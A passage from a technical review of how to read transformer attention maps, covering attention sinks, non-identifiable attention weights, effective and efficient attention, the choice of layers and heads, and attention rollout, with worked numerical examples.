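Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much a head mixes information between positions, since too much mixing over many layers would make the hidden states nearly indistinguishable. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It affected the other hidden states much more when they had removed the beginning marker. They also trained small models with different context lengths. Sinks hardly formed at 128 tokens and became common at longer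 lengths, as the argument predicts.

Another of their experiments shows how much a model can depend on its sink. They trained a model of about 120 million parameters with the marker always in first place, then removed the marker during testing. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The loss uses natural logarithms, so this rise is equivalent to going from a choice among about 15 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 1,900. Some of the damage may have come from the unfamiliar input, because the model had never processed text without the marker. When the marker had no fixed place in training, removing it made almost no difference, because the first ordinary token served as the sink.

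Hiding the sink's column and rescaling the remaining weights can make an idle head look attentive. If a head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.04 to "dreadful" and 0.01 to all other tokens combined, the rescaled map shows "dreadful" at 0.8, even though that word's contribution to the head's output is as small as before.

Ignoring the first column would not exclude every sink. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining all positions. Their sinks move between steps and often fall on white space or on masks that stand for missing tokens. As in other language models, the sink is the token with the smallest norm, so a token's norm is a better clue than its position.

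### Registers and gates

Vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, also have some tokens whose hidden states have unusually large norms. *BOS Summary* (2026) recounts that these led researchers to add register tokens, which are extra learned positions that correspond to no part of the image and that the model can use instead of patches. Registers should make heatmaps over the patches cleaner, but the heatmaps then leave out any attention that went to the registers, so the visible weights may sum to much less than 1.

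Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* cites recent work arguing that, in models that combine images and text, the sink holds structured information about the whole input and affects the generated text. This is compatible with the findings on short vectors, because a sink's vector can be short but not zero, and different models may use their sinks differently. A large weight on the first token is therefore not enough to show that a head is idle, and one also has to measure the vector.

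Gu and colleagues tried to remove the need for sinks by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to 1. A head can then give every position a weight near zero. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, sinks returned when the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their total, which suggests that the fixed sum is one cause of sinks.

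*Attention sinks are provably necessary in softmax transformers*, cited in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), makes a stronger claim in its title, with evidence from tasks in which a trigger determines what the model should do. This does not conflict with the sigmoid results because the claim is about softmax.

Gated attention keeps softmax but gives a head another way to add almost nothing to the output. A gate multiplies the head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1, which the model computes separately for each position. Qiu and colleagues describe their gated models as free of attention sinks. They had measured sinks in an ungated model with 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), that model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

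A gate that removes the sink makes the attention map easier to look at but the weights harder to interpret. If the gate multiplies the head's output by a single factor γ, position j contributes γαⱼf(xⱼ). When γ is close to zero, a word with a large weight and a long vector still adds almost nothing, and the heatmap no longer shows a sink from which the reader might have guessed this.

### Different weights, identical output

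Some changes to the weights do not change the head's output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are not identifiable when the input is long enough.

Take the row of weights a with which a head updates one position in a text of n tokens. Stack the transformed vectors f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) as the rows of a matrix T, so that the head returns aT. Now add a change ã to the weights. The new row a + ã gives the same output and is still a valid set of attention weights if it meets three conditions:

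1. ãT = 0, so the change adds nothing to the output.
2. The entries of ã sum to 0, so the new weights still sum to 1.
3. aⱼ + ãⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, so no weight becomes negative.

Every row of T comes from a value vector with d numbers, so T has rank at most d. The first condition therefore amounts to at most d independent equations, and the second adds one more. With n unknowns, at least n − d − 1 independent directions satisfy both. In BERT, d is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

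The third condition limits the size of the change. Softmax produces weights greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. The largest permitted step is the smallest value of aⱼ/|ãⱼ| among the positions whose weight falls. So when n is greater than d + 1, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. These sets may differ little from the original, though. If nearly all the weight is on one position, many directions allow only a tiny step before another weight reaches zero.

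The smallest case has three positions whose vectors are single numbers, 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.7, 0, 0.3) give

0.7 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6

and the weights (0.4, 0.6, 0) give

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 1.6

Here n − d − 1 = 1, and the only free direction is (1, −2, 1). Its entries sum to 0, and 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 is also 0. The two sets of weights are the end points of a line of solutions, because going further in either direction would make a weight negative. Softmax cannot produce the end points, since each contains an exact zero, but it can produce the points between them, such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Only the weights (1, 0, 0) give an output of exactly 1.

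These alternatives leave the head's whole output vector unchanged, so everything that later layers compute from it also stays the same, whereas the adversarial weights only kept the final prediction within a tolerance.

### Which weights the head can produce

The proof counts any positive numbers that sum to 1 as possible weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a real head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, which rules out many of them.

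To see why this matters for the three numbers above, suppose the keys are also 1, 2 and 3, and the query is a single number q. Softmax then gives the positions weights in proportion to e^q, e^(2q) and e^(3q). A larger q always shifts weight towards the higher values, so each q gives a different average. This head can therefore produce only one set of weights that gives 1.6, about (0.55, 0.29, 0.15). It cannot produce the other sets on the line, although they give the same average.

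The scores before softmax for a whole attention map form the matrix QKᵀ, whose rank cannot exceed the length of a key vector. The head can produce an alternative map only if a score matrix within that limit yields it. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and used reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each one, they constructed 1,000 alternative maps that met Brunner and colleagues' three conditions. All of these maps required score matrices with a rank above 64, the length of the key vectors, so the head could not have produced any of them.

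This is a serious gap in the original argument, but the experiment does not show that the weights are unique. Random alternatives almost always have a high rank, so a thousand random failures are weak evidence that a carefully chosen map would also fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that alternatives exist for the scores before softmax. For the weights after softmax, they postulate only that shorter keys make alternatives harder to find, and they still consider ordinary attention weights prone to be non-unique.

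Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested two ways of making the weights more identifiable. Shortening the keys from 64 numbers to 1 raised accuracy on the film reviews from 80.3% to 88.4%. Lengthening the value vectors to 512 numbers left no free directions in texts of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy with keys of length 64 was 87.7%. Neither change lowered accuracy here, but these were small classifiers on fairly simple tasks, and they suspect that harder tasks need longer keys.

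### Effective and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues respond to their own theorem by removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split each row a into a component that T maps to zero and a component at right angles to it. The second component, the effective attention, gives the same output as a, but its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1.

In BERT, the peak in attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappears from the effective attention, as does a peak in attention to punctuation in the last layers. This is a third piece of evidence that attention to [SEP] adds little.

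However, the correction usually changes nothing in texts of fewer than 64 tokens, because BERT then has no free directions and effective attention is identical to ordinary attention. A large weight on a very short vector therefore stays large. Kobayashi and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer their measure, which uses vector lengths and works for texts of any size.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) objects that weights are hard to interpret if they are not a probability distribution. Its method, efficient attention, removes only changes that also sum to zero, so each row still sums to 1. The table applies both methods to the example with the values 1, 2 and 3.

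| Weights | On value 1 | On value 2 | On value 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Effective attention, from either set | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| Efficient attention, from either set | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.6 |

Each method gives the same result for both sets of weights, as intended. But the two methods rank the positions in opposite orders, and both give weight to the second position, which the first set ignores. Neither method recovers what the head did, because each picks one set from all the sets of weights that would have given the same output, and the ranking depends on the rule for picking it.

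Efficient attention can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that it never is. With the same three values, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) have the efficient attention (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Efficient attention therefore has the same problem that Naim and Asher set out to fix. Their proof handles two positions and then assumes that longer rows reduce to that case.

Their causal defence rests on three experiments with the kind of classifier that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, not with transformers. Replacing the weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged. Ordinary weights and adversarial weights that gave similar predictions also had similar efficient attention. Finally, they replaced each weight α with 1 − α, which changed both the efficient attention and the predictions.

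The first of these results follows from the definition. The last is hard to interpret because the altered weights for a text of n words sum to n − 1. Unless one rescales them, the output layer receives a much larger vector than usual, and this alone could change the prediction.

Still, the defence is partly right, because two different rows of efficient attention always produce different head outputs if the vectors stay the same. But this also means that efficient attention contains no information beyond the head's output and the vectors that went into it. Showing that it affects the prediction only shows that the head's output does, which few people would dispute.

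### What the weights still determine

Weights can affect the output even if different weights could produce the same output, just as each number in 0.7 + 0.9 affects the total even though 0.4 + 1.2 also equals 1.6. Naim and Asher therefore draw too much from the theorem. They looked for unique weights because they believe that otherwise nobody can say that different weights would have changed the prediction. Brunner and colleagues also draw too much from it when they warn that explanations based on non-identifiable weights may be unwarranted.

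Whether changing a head's weights changes its output depends on the new weights. In the example, switching from (0.7, 0, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6, 0) leaves the output unchanged, but switching to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) raises it from 1.6 to 2.4. The same holds for longer texts. In BERT, the weights for one position in a 128-token text can vary in 127 independent directions while still summing to 1. If T has its full rank of 64 and no overlap with the constraint on the sum, 63 of those directions leave the output unchanged and 64 alter it. A random change to the weights will therefore almost certainly alter the output.

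Two different sets of weights make the output depend on the values differently, even when they produce the same output. If the second value changes from 2 to 0 and the weights stay fixed, the output with (0.7, 0, 0.3) stays at 1.6, because the second position has zero weight. With (0.4, 0.6, 0), the output falls to 0.4. The original weights predict both results correctly. Effective attention would predict a fall to about 1.14 in both cases, and efficient attention a fall to about 0.93.

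The theorem means that the weights can't be worked out from the output, but a person who draws a heatmap already has them, because the program recorded the weights that the head used. Together with the transformed vectors, those weights show exactly how the head produced this one sum.

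## Which layer and which head to read

The LLaMA model that Jain and Wiegreffe use as an example computes about 160,000 weighted sums for a text of 100 tokens, so showing a single heatmap means picking one of its 1,600 attention maps or merging them. Layers differ, partly because the heads in each one process different input, so the choice affects what the heatmap shows.

### What a hidden state contains

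Above the first layer, heads attend to hidden states that already mix several words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input word:

share of word i in state j = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the input vector of word i, eⱼ is the hidden state at position j after the chosen layer, and ∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which eⱼ changes with xᵢ. The shares for each hidden state sum to 1.

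| After layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts had 58 tokens on average, so an even split would give each token about 1.7%. After the last layer, a position's own token typically still has about 10%, six times an even share, but the other tokens together have nearly 90%.

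Brunner and colleagues also tried to recover each token from its hidden state. They trained a linear map from hidden states to input vectors, then picked the token in the same text whose input vector was closest to the map's output. After the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time.

The two results are compatible because a word can be easy to identify from a state without making up much of it. Suppose a text has ten words whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. A state is the sum of 0.19 times its own word's vector and 0.09 times each of the other nine. The state is then 81% context, but it is still closer to its own word's vector than to any other word's.

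That explains most but not all positions in BERT. At 30% of positions after the last layer, another word has the largest share, but the linear map fails at only 7%. So at 23% of positions or more, the map recovers the original word even though another word has a larger share. Presumably BERT keeps a trace of the word in directions where the context interferes little. Brunner and colleagues think that a state can gather context and keep the essence of its word, but they leave open how the two are related.

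Being able to recover a word from the hidden state at its position is weak evidence that a heatmap is right to label that state with the word. Suppose an earlier head copies evidence from "dreadful" into the state at "film", and a later head extracts that evidence. The label "film" is then wrong, even though a linear map could still recover "film" from the state.

### Mixing in newer language models

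Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same final state at the last position, whatever parameter values training produces. They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. It tries candidate tokens at the first position, runs the model on each, keeps the token whose state matches, and moves to the next position. The program recovered every token of 100 prompts in GPT-2, and of 50 shorter prompts in compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

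This result is stronger than the 93% in BERT, but it supports heatmap labels less than it seems to. The proof shows that the last state identifies the whole prompt. If being recoverable were enough for a state to stand for a word, the last state would stand for every word in the prompt. States can also differ very little. Among 100,000 prompts, the two most similar last states in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart, and later layers may not respond to such a small difference.

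Linear probes, a less powerful method, give a different result. These classifiers multiply a hidden state by one learned matrix. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained them to identify the token at the same position or a nearby one. In Llama 2 7B, at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, the probes could no longer reliably identify the current and previous tokens after the first few layers. For example, the model splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces these pieces with a representation of the whole word.

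On that account, a bright cell labelled "astern" would stand for the whole word "northeastern". The drop in the probes' accuracy is striking and appears in more than 80,000 words from Wikipedia, but the interpretation is less secure. When the researchers used the drop to list the model's implicit vocabulary, fewer than half of the sequences they found were names or words of several tokens, and they missed nearly all the other such names and words in the same articles.

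The results from the probes and the recovery program are compatible, because the program has all the earlier tokens and can run the whole model, while a probe only applies one matrix to one state. A later head works much like a probe, applying fixed matrices to each state, so the probes' failure is better evidence of what that head can easily use than the program's success is.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) also found signs of overwriting in GPT-2 Medium. It split hidden states into the original token's vector and everything the network had added, and found that the two parts point in somewhat opposite directions (cosine about −0.35). At that angle, an added part about 2.9 times as long as the token's vector would leave nothing of the hidden state in the token's direction, but the cosine alone does not show how often that happens. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic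 Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found that deeper states at a given position carry more information, which it attributes to the context that each layer adds.

The mixing probably affects some words more than others. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) proposes that common words with little meaning of their own absorb more from their context. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. The failures mostly involved common function words. That fits the proposal, but the vectors of such words also lie close together, so the search may have returned a nearby word instead.

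### Positions and words come apart

The mixing would be harmless if a head's attention to positions still matched its use of words. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) tested this in *Telling BERT's Full Story* on 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens. For every head, they compared the attention weights with two sets of shares, calculated as above. One set traces the head's output to the hidden states it received, and the other traces it back to the input words.

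The attention weights correlated strongly with the hidden states, above 0.7 in all but two of BERT's 144 heads and above 0.85 in 90% of heads. Their correlation with the input words fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. A late attention map is therefore a good guide to which positions a head responds to, but not to which input words.

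The good match between weights and shares is nearly built into the measure. If the weights stay fixed, the head's output changes by αᵢW_V per unit of change in state i, so the share is proportional to the weight regardless of the value vector's length. Pascual and colleagues also infer that heads attending to [SEP] are gathering general context stored there, which conflicts with the evidence that these heads are mostly idle. Their measure cannot show which view is right, because it does not account for the short value vectors at [SEP] and its shares sum to 1 however little the head adds.

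### Conventions in use

Recent papers differ considerably on which attention maps to read. Some use attention for engineering rather than explanation, but they involve the same choice and often give clearer reasons for it.

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention maps of a small vision transformer on a device to decide which image patches to send to a larger model on a server. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) tries to make language models more truthful by favouring tokens that the last layer predicts more strongly than an earlier layer does, and uses attention to pick the earlier layer. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaces single tokens and tracks the effect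 through the layers. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compares attention with five other explanation methods.

| Maps | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, row of the class token, averaged over heads | It is simple, and the classifier takes that token's state as input | Earlier systems that Im and colleagues review |
| First layers | Hidden states there still resemble their tokens | *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* |
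| A range of layers, such as 7 to 12 of 12 | Early maps are noisy, and the last layer shapes the class token directly | Im and colleagues |
| One layer, chosen afresh for each token that the model generates | Spread-out or concentrated attention may mark a useful layer | Sakai and colleagues |
| One head in place of the average | It gave more truthful answers | Sakai and colleagues |
| All layers, multiplied together by attention rollout | Information mixes between positions on the way up | Neely and colleagues |

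Another convention, common in early studies of BERT, is to sum or average the attention that a position receives across all layers. Brunner and colleagues object that the position may hold a different mixture of words in each layer. The total then combines weights on vectors that share little except their position in the text.

### Layers that tell different stories

Attention maps from different layers of a model can lead to different conclusions about the same input. Im and colleagues plotted the class token's attention in all 12 layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, for a photograph of a polecat. The early maps are noisy. In the middle layers attention concentrates on the animal, and in the last layers it shifts to parts of the background. Someone who looked only at a middle layer would conclude that the model had recognised the animal by looking at it, but the last layer might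 lead them to suspect that it had relied on the background.

The second conclusion need not follow. Im and colleagues suggest that by the last layer each patch has taken in information from other patches, so a bright background patch may hold information about the polecat. The late layers may also be using background patches as attention sinks. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, and a single photograph cannot show how often attention drifts to the background.

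Pascual and colleagues found that in English, German and Arabic versions of BERT, heads in the early layers attend mostly to earlier positions and heads in the later layers mostly to later ones. Someone who read only layer 2 would conclude that BERT interprets a word through what precedes it, while reading only layer 10 would suggest the reverse. When the researchers traced the heads' outputs back to the input words, the two directions were much more balanced, especially after layer 4. This is because the hidden states that late heads attend to at later positions already contain information from earlier words.

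The layer with the most concentrated attention weights can change from one token to the next. Sakai and colleagues identified this layer in LLaMA 7B by finding the lowest attention entropy. On questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it varied between layers 22 and 30 of the model's 32. A heatmap that always showed the layer with the lowest entropy would therefore switch layers several times within one answer.

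### Closest to the output

The usual argument for reading the last layer is that a classifier takes that layer's [CLS] state as input, but this justifies reading only the [CLS] row of each attention map. The other rows update positions that the classifier ignores, so changing them has no effect on the prediction. For a text of 100 tokens, an average over all the rows of a last-layer map includes 99 rows that could not have influenced the classifier's output.

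The [CLS] row itself covers only one step. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, the final state at [CLS] is

h⁽ᴸ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ)

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the input vector, aₗ is what the heads of layer l add at that position, and mₗ is what the feed-forward network adds. The last-layer map describes the weights behind a_L alone, one of 12 attention updates in the base version of BERT. If [CLS] took the evidence from "dreadful" in layer 5, the last map need not show it.

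The hidden states also change close to the output. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the previous token from the hidden states of an ordinary 12-layer language model. The probes' loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, equivalent to choosing among about 9 equally likely tokens at layer 10 and about 54 at layer 12. The last two layers seem to remove information about the text to make room for the next prediction. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues also found that a map trained to recover words from layer 11 worked much less well on layer 12, which they attribute to the training task that uses only [CLS].

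Attention maps from the first layers have the most trustworthy token labels, because a state that has passed through only one or two layers still mostly resembles its token. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* found that from about layer 8 of the model it examined, this resemblance no longer helps to interpret a state. But first-layer maps only show where information started to move, and the ten or more layers that follow can still discard it.

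### Closest to what people expect

Another way to choose is to take the map that looks most sensible, though how sensible a map looks can be only loosely connected to the model's performance. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained the attention parameters of a vision transformer to match records of where people look in photographs. The model's rollout maps became more like human gaze on all five measures, but its accuracy at naming objects did not change.

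People look slightly more at small objects than at large ones, while the original model attended more to large ones. After training on people's gaze records, the model attended slightly more to small objects (0.30, against 0.29 for large ones). Training on the same records paired with the wrong images did not produce this reversal.

These maps may well be accurate for the retrained model, since its attention did change. Using human agreement to choose among the maps of an ordinary model is a problem, however. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the rule selects whichever layer highlights the boat and hides the fault that an explanation should expose. Knights also notes that agreement with human gaze varies considerably between heads and layers, which makes this kind of selection easy.

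A recognisable linguistic pattern is a better reason to study a head, but it doesn't show that the head affected a particular prediction. The BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs is the natural choice for studying whether the model represents that relation. Using the same head to explain why a review was classified as negative would require separate evidence that the classification depended on it.

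Attention patterns between positions can also fade when someone traces them back to words. Pascual and colleagues did this for the standard patterns in BERT's attention maps. Vertical stripes, where every position attends to the same token, and diagonals, where each position attends to a neighbour, largely faded. Blocks, where each sentence attends to itself, survived only up to layer 4.

### Best at a task

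One can also choose the layers by testing how well each choice works. Im and colleagues ranked an image's 196 patches by attention, kept the top 60, 80 or 100, and had the larger model classify the image from those patches alone. They varied the starting layer and always ended at layer 12. Starting at layer 7 worked best for DeiT-Tiny, and its ranking beat both last-layer attention and full rollout for the numbers of patches that mattered for their system.

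This is much better than picking a map by eye, but the best layer depends on the details of the test. Layer 7 was also the best starting layer for DeiT-Base, but layer 5 was best for DeiT-Small, although all three models have 12 layers. The search always included the last layers, so it does not show whether the drift to the background does any harm. The test also used a second model to classify the patches, so it favors patches that are useful to that model, and DeiT-Tiny may not have relied on them.

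In the same paper, full rollout put most of its weight on the main object. Yet earlier work had found that patches chosen by full rollout gave lower accuracy than patches chosen by last-layer attention, unless the system kept only a small fraction of them. A map that outlines the object well may therefore not pick out the patches a classifier needs.

Sakai and colleagues found that two opposite rules for choosing a layer both succeeded. One rule picked the layer with the most concentrated attention, and the other picked the layer with the most spread-out attention. The table gives scores on TruthfulQA questions with several correct answers. DoLa is an existing method that chooses the layer from its predictions, without using attention.

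| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Most spread-out | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA 33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 |

Except in the smallest model, the rule for choosing a layer makes little difference. Most of the gain seems to come from comparing the last layer with some suitable earlier one, so a better score is weak evidence that the attention in the chosen layer had any particular meaning. The suitable layers also changed with the task. For LLaMA 7B, the upper half of the network did better in validation on TruthfulQA, while the lower half did better on FACTOR, a benchmark where the task is to identify the factually correct continuation of a text.

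Agreement with another explanation method is no better as a criterion for choosing a layer. Neely and colleagues found an average Kendall's tau of only 0.09 among five popular methods for a small version of BERT, so the "best" layer would depend on which method one chose as the standard.

### Largest causal effect

Of these rules, picking the head whose removal changes the output most comes closest to what people want from an explanation, because it tests whether the head matters. But the choice of head, and therefore of heatmap, still depends on which output is measured. The head that matters most for whether a review is positive may be irrelevant to whether it is about a film or a book.

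The most important attention may also be in a row that few people would think to plot. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) studied how Qwen3 8B, a language model, repeats a name that appeared earlier in its prompt. It cut individual attention links and found that attention from surrounding context tokens to the name affects whether later tokens can copy it. Yet the context tokens do not store the name unless they have a special relationship with it in meaning. A heatmap of the last position's attention would omit these links, and a heatmap of the context tokens' attention would give the false impression that most of them carry the name forward.

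The attention map doesn't show the vectors that the head moves, even for the right output and the right row. When a head has a large effect, those vectors are worth examining too.

### Heads have numbers but no order

Within a layer, the heads' outputs simply add up:

layer's update at position i = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕᵢⱼ fₕ(xⱼ)

Here h numbers the heads, and fₕ is the transformation that head h applies to a state. Because the order of a sum doesn't matter, swapping two heads along with all their parameters gives exactly the same model. A head's number is therefore only a label, and head 6 in one layer has no special connection to head 6 in the next layer or to head 6 in a copy of the model trained from another seed.

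Heads that share a number in different layers are unrelated, which undermines one of the findings of Sakai and colleagues. They tested each head number by using only that head in each of eight candidate layers of LLaMA 7B. Head 6 did best, with a score of 38.4 against 36.8 for the average of all 32 heads. But "head 6" is a set of eight heads grouped only by their number. Randomly renumbering the heads in each layer would make "head 6" a different set without changing any answer the model gives under ordinary decoding. There are 32⁸, or about a trillion, ways to take one head from each of eight layers, and the study tested 32 of them.

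Averaging over heads avoids this problem because an average doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, but it discards information. The average weight determines the layer's update only if every head applies the same transformation, and such heads would be largely redundant.

Suppose a layer has two heads and the text is "good film". The word "good" contributes +3 towards a positive verdict through head 1 and −3 through head 2, while "film" contributes nothing through either.

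| Head 1's weight on "good" | Head 2's weight on "good" | Average weight | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −2.4 |

The averaged heatmap puts half the weight on each word in all three cases, but the layer raises the verdict in the first, doesn't change it in the second and lowers it in the third.

### Choosing after looking

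With so many attention maps, some will fit almost any explanation by chance. Suppose someone believes that a model classified a review as negative because of the word "dreadful", and looks for a head that gives that word the largest weight in the relevant row. In a text of 100 tokens, a head whose largest weight fell on a random token would match 1% of the time. At that rate, about 16 of the LLaMA model's 1,600 heads would match, or about 48 if any of three negative words counted as a match.

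Accidental matches are likely even in a small model. BERT's 144 heads would produce between one and two per text on average and, if the heads were independent, at least one in about 76% of texts. Real heads are neither random nor independent. Many give most of their attention to a sink, which lowers the number of matches, while others consistently favour rare or nearby words, which can raise it. Estimating the true rate requires a comparison, such as counting how many heads highlight a neutral word of similar length, frequency and position.

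Researchers have even more maps to choose from if they can also average maps across layers. A model with 40 layers has 820 runs of consecutive layers, counting single layers, and each run gives another map. Researchers usually publish only the map they chose, without saying how many they looked at first.

Checking the chosen head on new texts quickly rules out most accidental matches. If each match had an independent 1% chance, then of the 16 heads that fit the first review, an expected 0.16 would also fit the second. A head that keeps matching is probably not doing so by accident, but it may still not explain the verdict. For example, a head that always highlights rare adjectives will pick out "dreadful", "tedious" and "superb" whether or not the verdict depends on that head. The new texts should therefore include some where the proposed explanation predicts that the head will not respond.

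Sakai and colleagues checked the stability of their best head, head 6, on five random sets of 100 questions. It ranked first in three sets, second in another, and outside the top three in the fifth. That is too consistent to be pure luck. But all the questions came from the benchmark where they had noticed head 6, so the check does not show that its advantage would carry over to other tasks.

### Fixing the choice beforehand

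The rules above for choosing a layer disagree largely because they answer different questions, and a sufficiently specific question may leave only one reasonable attention map. For example, to find out whether a classifier's [CLS] position takes evidence directly from damning words in the last layer, one has to look at the [CLS] rows of that layer. The objections to the last layer apply to reading those rows as an account of the whole prediction.

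When the question leaves several candidates, researchers can choose among them on one set of texts and test the choice on another. Sakai and colleagues did this with ranges of layers. They split the TruthfulQA questions in two and used validation to select the range, rather than choosing it from the final scores. Im and colleagues stated their purpose clearly, compared their range with the obvious alternatives and repeated the search for two other models. They compared the methods in the same setting they had used to search for the range, which may make the winner look better than it is, though the effect is probably small because there were only 12 possible starting layers.

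Testing whether a head's attention map helps explain a model's output requires measuring that output. Suppose researchers choose a head because it attends to damning words in 200 reviews, and write down the prediction that moving its weight from those words to neutral ones will make negative verdicts less likely. They can then test this on 200 new reviews and repeat the intervention with randomly chosen heads from the same layer. If the chosen head has a clearly larger effect, its map can be part of an explanation of negative verdicts in reviews like these. If the random heads have just as large an effect, the chosen head has a suggestive map but no special role.

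## Combining the maps of all layers

A single attention map shows one step between hidden states, most of which already mix information from several words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention in the upper layers back to the input words. Both use only the attention weights and merge the maps of all layers into one, so they seem to remove the need to choose a layer and head.

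### Attention rollout step by step

1. In each layer, average the heads' attention maps into one map W.
2. Add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the residual connection. Halve the sum so that every row again adds up to 1:

   Â = 0.5W + 0.5I

3. Multiply these matrices from the top layer L down to the first:

   R = Â_L Â_{L−1} … Â₁

4. Take the row of R for the output position, such as [CLS]. Its entries are the shares of the input positions.

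Multiplying the layers' matrices adds up the paths from the output position to each word. At each layer, a path either stays at its position or moves to one that the position attends to. A path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, and a word's share is the sum of the weights of all paths that end at that word. With 100 tokens and 12 layers, 10²² paths lead from the output position to any one word, but matrix multiplication computes their sum without listing them.

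Suppose a transformer has two layers with one head each and three positions: the output position, word 2 and word 3. In layer 1, word 2 attends only to word 3, while word 3 and the output position attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the output position attends 0.8 to word 2 and 0.2 to word 3. Someone who looks only at layer 2 would rank word 2 above word 3.

After step 2, the output position's row in layer 2 is 0.5 on itself, 0.4 on word 2 and 0.1 on word 3. In layer 1, word 2's row is 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on word 3, and the other two rows stay as they were. The shares are therefore

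word 2: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

word 3: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3

output position: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Word 3 now ranks first, because half of what layer 2 takes from position 2 came from word 3. The remaining 0.5 stays with the output position. If that position holds a class token, this share belongs to no word, so Im and colleagues drop it and rescale the rest.

Abnar and Zuidema tried rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb has to agree with "key". Above layer 3, the [CLS] position spread its attention almost evenly, so the raw maps showed no pattern. Rollout still picked out particular words, usually the subject and the noun that might be mistaken for it. In one sentence the model got wrong, rollout gave a fairly high share to a plural noun that was not the subject. Abnar and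 Zuidema suggest that this can explain the error, but they warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

### What the multiplication leaves out

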